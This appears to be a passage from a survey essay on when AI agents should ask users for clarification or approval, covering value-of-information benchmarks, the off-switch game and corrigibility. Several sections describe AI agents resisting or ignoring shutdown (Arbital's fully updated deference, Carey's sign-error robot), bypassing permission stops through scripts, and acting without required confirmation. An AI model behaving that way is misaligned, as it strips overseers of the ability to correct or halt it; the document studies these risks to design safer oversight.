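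The animal game suggests how much the agent overestimates the value of a question. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess is right one time in 100. After one yes-or-no answer, the agent can make one guess for "yes" and another for "no", so it is right at most two times in 100. The first question is therefore worth 0.01, and an agent that calculated the myopic value correctly would never start asking at any of the costs in the table. Yet in the main results, Gemini asked 8.5 questions per animal game at a cost of 0.01 and 4.2 at 0.05. In the example game, the agent valued a question at 0.26 when its stated confidence in its best guess was 5%. At that confidence, a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.05, or 0.10 if "maybe" counts as a third answer.

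This error may have helped when the penalty per question was small. Early questions in the game are worth asking only as part of a series, but a myopic calculation values each question on its own. The inflated estimates kept the agent asking. At 0.20 per question, the full series isn't worth asking, because telling 100 animals apart takes about seven well-chosen questions, for a total penalty of 1.4 against a reward of 1.

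The diagnoses were still worth asking about. In the main results, at a cost of 0.05 per question, Gemini diagnosed half of the patients correctly after about seven questions. At 0.20 per question, the same result would be worth 5 − 1.4 = 3.6. An agent that asked only about patients and guessed the animals without asking would score about 3.7, far above both figures in the last row of the table. At 0.10 it would score about 4.4. The agent probably lost by asking about animals, where the stakes were too low to justify the questions.

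Choosing among several questions makes overestimates more likely. The agent writes five questions each time and asks the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose all five are worthless, and the estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then exceed 0.1 in 58% of cases. Poor calibration adds to the problem. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

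The GPT-4.1 agent also asked almost as many questions when the cost per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Its average fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 in the animal game and from 8.1 to 8.0 in the diagnoses.

### When the user can correct the agent

As described earlier, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program, REVOIR, compares asking first with acting first and being corrected afterward. To save computation, it sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning, instead of simulating whether the user would object to each answer. So when the agent is 70% sure of the meaning, REVOIR puts the chance of a correction at 30%.

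The main test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user, and its prompt gave the intended meaning of each question. The same model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the agent's first answer was final, while in the other the simulated user could reject it and clarify the question.

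Words carry no penalty up to a set budget, so a larger budget allows more questions. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Clarifications" counts both questions and corrections.

| Method | Clarifications, first answer final | Grade | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
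| Same program, rewarded for information, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When users could correct the agent, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications at six of its seven budgets and slightly more at the smallest. Every other method that asked questions needed more. The grades differed much less, and the ordinary reasoning agent slightly outscored REVOIR once corrections were possible. REVOIR's main advantage with this model is that it asks less of the user for about the same quality, but it uses four to eight times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

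More reasoning did not make an ordinary agent better at asking for clarification. The researchers ran one on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its grades rose only slightly and unevenly. The researchers suspect that the agent used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

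With some reasoning allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat every method that asked questions, apparently because they covered several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. This worked well because the grading did not penalise length. It would not help an agent deciding whether to delete files, because the agent can't both delete and keep them.

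REVOIR did better in a second test, in which an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR. Even without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%. The comparison isn't exact, because REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the others could ask as they went. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for REVOIR.

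### Missing details in a tool call

An agent usually acts by calling a tool, such as a booking system, and filling in its parameters. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* to get probabilities without asking the model how confident it is. A parameter gets a certainty of 1 if the user has specified it, or 1/4 if the user hasn't and it has four possible values. Multiplying the certainties of all the parameters gives the certainty of the whole call.

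SAGE-Agent values a question by how much the answer should raise its chance of choosing the right action. Suppose "cancel my subscription" could mean pausing it (0.5), ending it next month (0.3) or ending it now (0.2). A question that separates all three raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. If the agent asked only "pause or cancel?", it would be right with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so that question is worth 0.3.

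These values are correct only if all mistakes are equally bad. The formula gives the same weight to pausing a subscription the user wanted to end, which is easy to fix, and ending one they wanted to pause, which may not be. It also penalizes only repeat questions about a parameter, not the first, so it doesn't account for the time an interruption takes.

The researchers tested the agent on requests involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the model, the results were:

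| Method | Tool calls fully correct | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.7 |
| Agent that asks to reduce uncertainty | 45.6% | 3.4 |
| Agent with the tools' parameters in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.6 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.4 |

The 7–39% improvement that Suri and colleagues report is relative to the other methods' scores, and amounts to 4 to 17 percentage points. Much of the gain over the basic agent seems to come from knowing the tools' parameters, since adding them to the prompt closes most of the gap. The reduction in questions is clearer. When the original request already contained everything needed, SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task, while the other methods asked at least two.

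### Rewarding information or better decisions

Training can also teach a model to ask questions, and the result depends on what the training rewards. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question for how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. They write the goal as text and measure the average change in its log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

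In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange lowers the average from −3.26 to −3.32 and earns a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay raises it to −2.62 and earns 0.65. Asking nothing earns 0, so the model learns to ask only when the answer is likely to be informative.

The first attempt failed because the model learned to ask vague questions, such as "Is there any additional information?", over and over. The simulated customer answered them by revealing the next part of its goal. The researchers switched to a stricter customer, which answers such questions with "No, that's all."

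The researchers trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on retail tasks and paired it with five different agents in simulated customer service. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. Most of the improvement came from airline tasks, which the model had not seen in training. There were only 50 of these, so the 5.4-point gain amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. The researchers also tested one agent with a customer who explained everything at the start. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 15.4% without any clarification and 17.8% with the trained model, so missing information was a small part of that agent's problem.

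The reward measures how well the model can reproduce the goal, not how much the answer improves what the agent does. An answer giving a long order number could receive as much reward as one giving a spending limit. Suri and colleagues' training reward also ignores the stakes, giving more reward for asking when the agent is uncertain and for acting when it is confident. Training with it still taught models when to ask. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% on a test of choosing whether to ask, act, decline or answer directly. *InfoPO* instead rewards exchanges that change what the agent does next, though a change of action is not always an improvement.

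Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested REVOIR against a version that differs only in seeking to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the answer. Both versions use the same list of meanings and the same simulated replies. The version that sought to reduce uncertainty gave slightly worse answers. With the smallest budget and no corrections, both versions asked about two questions, and REVOIR scored 0.537 while the other scored 0.526. With the largest budget, REVOIR scored 0.553 and asked 5.6 questions, while the other scored 0.536 and asked 9.1.

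### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

Most tests can't show whether a particular question was worth asking, because nobody knows what each missing fact was worth. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, overcame this by using planning problems that a computer can solve exactly. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator knows several facts that are missing from both. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" doesn't reveal them.

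A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. To value a missing fact, the researchers consider two cases, one where the fact is true and one where it is false, and find the plan whose larger loss across the two is smallest. That larger loss is how much the agent could lose by not knowing the fact. Calculating it requires no probabilities, unlike calculating the value of information, but both are 0 when the same plan is best in either case.

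In a task with two vehicles, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline matters to the planner but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not, although the two sound equally important. Bad news can also be useless to the planner. In a task about blending sweets, an updated price for glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The first vehicle's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on rides is worth 0 by itself, but 0.141 to an agent that knows the other facts. An agent that values each question separately, using only the records, would never ask about the limit.

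The researchers tested four recent models as ordinary agents, without a value-of-information calculation. They paired many of the facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't, and counted how many of each kind each agent had learned before it submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts learned | Look-alikes learned | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
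|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that asked regularly learned useful facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than look-alikes. Each model attempted each task only once, so these gaps are imprecise. In one harder group of 17 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes, which is no better than choosing questions without regard to the plan.

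Missing information is the main obstacle for these models, unlike for the weaker agent in Deng and colleagues' test. When they had to ask, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver that scores the plans could also rank the questions. Nobody has tested that on these tasks, so it isn't known how much of the gap a value-of-information rule would close.

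### Wrong answers and permanent losses

The person in the running example approves 30% of bad deletions, and the loss from a bad deletion is six times the gain from a good one. None of the five studies reproduced both conditions.

| Study | Who answered | Could answers be wrong? | Could the agent correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | apparently a program | not by design | no, the first choice was final |
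| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | a simulated user | no, but some users gave no real answer | in one version of the main test |
| Suri and colleagues | a simulated user | not by design | it could retry calls that failed |
| Deng and colleagues | a simulated customer | not by design | not always |
| Tang and colleagues | people, then a simulator based on them | rarely, but often incomplete | two revisions, scored separately |

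Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest to testing a fallible person. In an additional test, the simulated user answered a fifth of the agent's requests with unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user did not account for such replies, but REVOIR still gave the best answers with both language models when the first answer was final. When corrections were possible, it came first with the larger model. With the smaller model, it scored within 0.004 of the version that seeks information and asked about half as many questions. The pattern held when the researchers raised the share of unhelpful replies to as much as 90%, while the ordinary reasoning agents got visibly worse.

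A brush-off wastes a question but doesn't mislead the agent. In the running example, at a belief of 0.7, the person's answer is worth 1.25. If she declines to answer one time in five, that value falls to 1.0. If she instead clicks "yes" without reading in one case out of five, and the agent doesn't know this, the agent loses 1.2 on average by following her answers. REVOIR's robustness to inattentive users is therefore little evidence of how it would cope with careless approvals.

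Of the groups discussed here, only Tang and colleagues had their agents question people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. They had the facts in front of them and a program that checked each plan, so the study shows how people pass on what they know, not how often they are mistaken. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, participants rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

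REVOIR instructs its simulated user to follow every rejection with a sentence that points towards the intended meaning. If real users often say only that something is wrong, corrections are worth less than in REVOIR to an agent that acts first and relies on them, and asking first is worth more. The simulated user may also object too often. Human judges reviewed 18 answers that it had rejected and would have accepted 10 of them.

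The tests almost entirely leave out permanent losses. None of the scoring systems made a wrong action worse than doing nothing, which amounts to setting *L* to 0. In the running example, an agent with *L* = 0 should delete the files at any belief above 0, so an answer would have no value to it. The tested agents had a reason to ask only because they had to choose among several actions. The tests therefore measure how well an agent works out which action to take, but not whether it knows when not to act.

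One of Deng and colleagues' cases shows why the difference matters. An airline customer asked for a cabin upgrade costing "up to $600", a limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The model that asks questions runs only after the agent has used a tool. By the time it asked what the limit covered, the agent had already made the upgrade without the confirmation the airline's rules required. The price turned out to be within the customer's budget.

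## Whether the agent's own estimate should decide

The value-of-information criterion uses the agent's belief twice, first to decide whether to ask and then to decide what to do with the answer. If that belief is wrong, the agent may skip a question it needed to ask, or ask and then overrule a correct objection. One remedy is to make the agent ask and obey, but obeying can leave it worse off than not asking.

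### Learning from an answer and obeying it

Suppose the person in the running example becomes so careless that her catch rate falls to 0.05. Her pass rate is still 0.95, so the two add up to 1 and her answers carry no information. An agent that treats her answers as evidence ignores them and gets 3, as it would without asking. An agent that obeys them cancels one deletion in twenty at random. Each deletion is worth 3 on average, so obeying her loses the agent an average of 0.15, in addition to the query cost.

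Free evidence can't be worth less than 0 to an agent that may disregard it, but a promise to obey removes that freedom. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant that is about to book a hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If she never errs, proposing the booking and doing as she says is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, obeying her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is still worth 40, because the assistant would book even if she said no. Obeying her is worth less than booking at once when her error rate is above about 1.2%.

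### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied obedience of this kind, using the noisily rational person described earlier as their model of human error. In their game a robot has three moves. It can act at once and so bypass the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off, and the robot can't overrule her. The robot wants what is best for her but is unsure of the action's value to her, *U*. Its incentive to defer is

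E[approval chance × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. In the running example *U* is 10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, and she approves these actions with probability 0.95 and 0.3. The first term is 8.55 − 1.8 = 6.75, the second is 3, and the incentive is 3.75, the same as the value of her answer. The two agree because an agent with a belief of 0.9 would choose to follow her anyway. At a belief of 0.99 it would not, and the incentive to defer is −0.075 while the value of information is 0.

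If the person never errs, the robot's incentive to defer can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly certain which. She allows every good action and stops every bad one, so deferring to her is worth as much as perfect information, which is 6 for the deletion.

The result fails when the robot is confident and the person is noisy. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive equals

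σ² × (average sensitivity of her approval to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on *U*, and the second is what it would lose if she overrode it at random. For a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the running example (μ = 3, σ = 21) and a noise level of 20, the terms are about 4.5 and 1.4, so deferring gains 3.1. If the robot is surer of itself and σ is 5, the terms are 0.3 and 1.4, so deferring loses 1.1. The toddler in the self-driving car is an extreme case of such a loss.

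Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the particular formula for her errors. They treat a person who sometimes errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good (*p*), the average gain if it is good (*G*), the average loss if it is bad (*L*), and her chance of deciding correctly in each case (*a* and *d*). The formula for the deletion therefore also applies when gains and losses vary.

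They present this as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of error, but it also requires that her chance of being right not depend on the size of the gain or loss. Suppose half of the bad deletions lose 20 and half lose 100. She catches all of the large losses and 40% of the small ones, so her catch rate is still 0.7 and the average loss is still 60. The five numbers put the value of her answer at 3.75, but the true value is 4.95, because the bad deletions she approves each lose only 20.

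### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its file-deletion example, the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether its deletion code was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system gains 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and loses 5, while running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly and loses 1.

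If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages 1. The agent does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which averages 1.75. So it is sometimes best for the agent not to ask, even though the person makes no errors in this game and shares the agent's goal.

One would expect it to defer more to a person who knows more. Garber and colleagues show that this can be false, with three versions of the system and two types of code:

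| Version | Payoff with code A | Payoff with code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she knows only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask, which gives an average of 1. If she knows the full number, the agent should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 1.33. Because the agent asks only about B, she can infer from the question that the code is B, and she approves it on 1.1 and 2.0 but not on 1.0. If the agent asked about both types, she couldn't tell which one she was approving.

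Here the agent defers less and the result is better, provided she draws the right inference. If she ignores what a question implies, giving her more information can make the result worse, and the agent then has a reason to prefer that she stay uninformed. In the first example, this problem goes away if the agent can tell her which code it has. She can then make every decision herself, and the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without making the result worse. A limited message is not always enough, and in some games being able to send one makes the best agent defer less. Their model also assumes that asking has no downside, which is not true of a permission prompt.

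*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also allows that a person may be unable to say which option she prefers, because she may have several standards in mind that rank the options differently. Her click on "yes" is then weaker evidence of what she wants than the game assumes.

### Agents that have learned enough, or think they have

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that this is often appropriate. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers from them what she wants. A robot that always obeys can never do better than her orders, while one that acts on its best inference does at least as well on average if its model of her is correct. As this second robot learns, it obeys less, until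 it follows only the orders that are right. It eventually gains most from disobeying people who err often, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

The researchers then gave the robot a wrong model. In their simulations, the person cared about ten features of each action. A robot that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still learned what she wanted. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had just followed orders. An agent deleting files has this problem if its model covers their age and size but not who uses them. When the person objects because a colleague needs an old file, the model can't explain the objection, so the agent treats it as a mistake.

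*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the fault is a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the gamble whatever the person tells it. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than the robot can earn in the rest. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the error it was meant to guard against also makes the robot confident enough to ignore the command.

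Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a related argument. It describes an AI that thinks one of three objectives is right and that people know which. When the AI starts pursuing the first, its programmers reach for the off switch, so it concludes that the first is wrong and the other two are equally likely. Suppose, using invented scores, that a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is right, and that people left to themselves would score 60. Accepting shutdown is then better than pursuing the compromise, but the AI could score 100 by avoiding the switch, learning which objective is right by watching people, and then pursuing it. The uncertainty that seemed to make the AI accept shutdown therefore gives it a reason to resist until it has finished learning.

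One reply is that an agent that has really learned what people want should defer less. If people would agree with the agent's estimate of 100, they lose by switching it off. In a discussion titled *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one commenter says he just wants an AI that does good things and not bad ones, and doesn't consider lasting deference essential. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues see the decline in obedience as a feature, while Carey sees it as a bug.

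The two sides disagree more about whether anyone can give an AI the right starting point than about the mathematics. An AI can learn only among the possibilities its designers included. If they left out the truth, more evidence makes the AI confident of something false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether to make paperclips. Arbital concedes that a starting point sure to lead to the right values would solve most of the problem, but says nobody knows how to write one.

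The reply is therefore correct about an agent whose beliefs are justified, but it is of little help to someone who has to decide whether those beliefs are justified. Neth makes a similar point about the off-switch game. The game was attractive because the robot would defer even if its designers had not specified human preferences exactly. But once the person can err, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs, which are presumably as hard to get right as the preferences.

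### What a wrong estimate costs in the running example

Suppose the evidence warrants a belief of 0.9 in the deletion, but the agent reaches a different figure. It knows the person's true pass and catch rates, and the query cost is 1.

| Agent's belief | What the agent does | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | drops the deletion without asking | 0 |
| 0.80 | asks and does as she says | 5.75 |
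| 0.90 | asks and does as she says | 5.75 |
| 0.96 | asks and does as she says | 5.75 |
| 0.99 | deletes without asking | 3 |

The agent asks at any belief between 0.69 and 0.965, so its estimate can be off by a fair amount without changing what it does. Outside that range it doesn't ask. At 0.99 it values her answer at 0 instead of 3.75 and loses 2.75 each time. Even if she objected without being asked, it would delete the files, although the deletion would then be worth about −33.

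Underconfidence loses more on average, since an agent at 0.60 gives up 5.75. But a user can see that the files are still there and tell the agent to go ahead. An overconfident agent destroys files, and its overconfidence is harder to detect because an agent that never asks gets no answers that might show its confidence is misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. That is good advice, but it doesn't cover what a designer should do until the agent's uncertainty is represented accurately.

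### Fixed stops for listed actions

A designer can instead list actions that always require a person's approval, as Claude Code does for dangerous delete commands. Such a list doesn't depend on *p*, but it protects against overconfidence only if a no is binding. If an agent with a belief of 0.99 has to ask but may then decide for itself, it deletes the files even after a no, and asking only adds the query cost of 1.

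A yes doesn't have to be binding. The loss of 4.25 from obeying her at a belief of 0.5 comes entirely from deletions that the agent makes only because she approved them. If her yes permits the deletion without requiring it, the agent can still drop it. With a binding no, the agent then loses only the good deletions that she blocks, which are worth at most (1 − *a*)*G*, or 0.5 in the running example. This limit doesn't depend on *L*, so it stays the same however bad a mistake would be.

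If the agent's 0.99 is justified, a stop with a binding no loses 1.075, which is the query cost plus the 0.075 lost by obeying. If the agent is overconfident and the right figure is 0.9, the stop gains 2.75. Stopping is therefore worthwhile on average if more than about 28% of the deletions that the agent rates at 0.99 should be rated 0.9.

All this assumes that the person is paying attention. Even when 0.9 is the right figure, stopping is worthwhile only if her catch rate is above 0.24, and the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were well below that. Too many prompts wear people out, so a long list of stops can make them less attentive at the ones that matter most.

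The agent must also be unable to bypass the stop. When Carey's robot is hard-coded to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe option first and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. If a faulty robot can take a route where the command never reaches it, the average is negative again. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, it shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward set to make it indifferent, the outcome depended on whether avoiding the button brought a trivial penalty or a trivial benefit.

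A coding agent can bypass a stop without any such motive. If the prompt appears only for delete commands, a script that deletes files as one of its steps may not trigger it. The stop therefore belongs in the file system or the permission system, where it applies to the deletion however the agent carries it out. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the rest contains large errors. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

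Some rules that look fixed still depend on the agent's estimate. *Proactive Service Agents* proposes two limits that no expected benefit can outweigh. A verified record must show that the agent has permission for the action, and the probability of a severe loss must be below a set level. Only the second limit depends on what the agent believes, because the agent estimates that probability. With a ceiling of 5%, the limit stops an agent that is 90% sure deleting the files won't cause a severe loss, but it doesn't stop an agent that is wrongly 99% sure.

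### Asking in unfamiliar situations

No list covers everything an agent might do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that decides when to ask by comparing its situation with earlier ones. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, but the agent never observes that chance. It aims to maximise the product of these chances over the whole run, which accounts for how small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand steps.

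Without further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, however cautious it is otherwise. This holds even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

The second result is that, as the run gets longer, a suitable agent can ask on a share of steps that approaches zero, while the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and its mentor's also approaches zero. This gap is in total risk over the run, and keeping it small is a much stronger requirement than keeping the average risk per step low.

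This guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent doesn't need to know the constant. The second is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues consider two kinds of class, and for the broader kind, the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.

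The agent doesn't need to estimate the probability that the pending action is right. This avoids a weakness of many earlier methods, which start from a list of possible worlds and, much like Carey's robot, fail if the true one is missing. But somebody has to define which situations count as similar, or at least trust that a suitable definition exists. Two folders of old log files may look alike in every recorded respect, even though a colleague's quarterly report uses data from the second. If the mentor has approved deleting the first, the agent may delete the second without asking.

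The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, who may be fallible. An agent that learns from someone who lets through 30% of bad deletions can meet the guarantee and still lose files. In the model, the mentor's policy is fixed, so she doesn't tire. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't cover an agent's first afternoon on a new project.

### A fixed minimum with the calculation above it

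These rules fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to combine them. An operator could require the agent to stop and ask before any action on a short list and in situations unlike any it has dealt with before, and to obey if the answer is no. The agent would use the value-of-information calculation everywhere else, so the calculation could add questions but never remove a required one. Overconfidence would still do some harm on unlisted actions in familiar situations, but most of those actions should be reversible.

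Milli and colleagues tested a robot that obeys its first ten orders even when its own estimate favors a different action. During this period, it checks how often the action it would infer from a single order matches that order. With the inference method they used, a robot with an adequate model should find a match nearly every time. If it doesn't, it treats its model as missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without this rule when features were missing from the model, and just as well later on when none were.

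A similar trial would work for deletions. An agent that rates them at 0.99 could still ask about the first hundred. The person in the running example would reject about 6 of them if that rating is right, and 11 or 12 if the correct figure is 0.9. A hundred answers won't always show which figure is right, but 12 rejections would give the agent good reason to keep asking.

Carey objects that such trials rely on the part of the agent that may be broken. He imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action from then on. The operator should therefore do the counting from the system's own logs, and should keep making the agent stop before irreversible actions even after it passes.

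A minimum isn't a guarantee either. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The person in the running example blocks 5% of good deletions, so she doesn't meet the equivalent condition. Making her no binding means losing those good deletions, but it removes the need to trust the agent's opinion of her objections.

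### Consent and responsibility

So far, every reason for asking has been to gain information. Suppose an agent knows for certain that a user would agree to let it delete her old files. The agent would learn nothing from her answer, so the value of information is 0. It may still need to ask, because they are her files and she hasn't agreed yet.

In this case, her yes authorises the deletion without making it more likely to be what she wants. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore separates the agent's belief about what a user would permit from a record of what she has permitted. The record lists the actions, the objects they apply to, the purpose and the date permission ends. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes it. When a user has accepted the agent's last twenty suggestions, the agent has evidence about her preferences but does not have her permission for the next action.

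The calculation could account for a lack of consent by subtracting a penalty for every unauthorised action. The survey rejects that approach because a large enough expected benefit would outweigh the penalty. An agent that overestimates its own usefulness would be the most likely to expect a benefit that large.

A user can consent in advance, for example to the deletion of anything in a temporary folder, and the agent then needs to ask only if it is unsure whether a file is covered. In the case from Anthropic's log, the request to "clean up old branches" plausibly authorised the agent to delete the user's own copies. Whether it also covered the shared server depends on what the user was entitled to permit as well as what they meant. If some of the branches belonged to colleagues, the agent may have needed to ask them. The person whose consent matters may know less about the files than somebody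 else on the team, so an agent that chooses whom to ask by the value of the answer can choose the wrong person.

Responsibility is a further reason to ask. When a deletion goes wrong, the people affected want to know who decided on it, and they can find out from a recorded approval. But the person who approved it is truly responsible only if she could see what she was approving and had a real chance to refuse. A user who clicks "yes" when the prompt doesn't show what the command will do has neither judged the deletion nor meaningfully agreed to it. The prompt then mainly shifts blame from the company that built the agent to the user, without making the files any safer.
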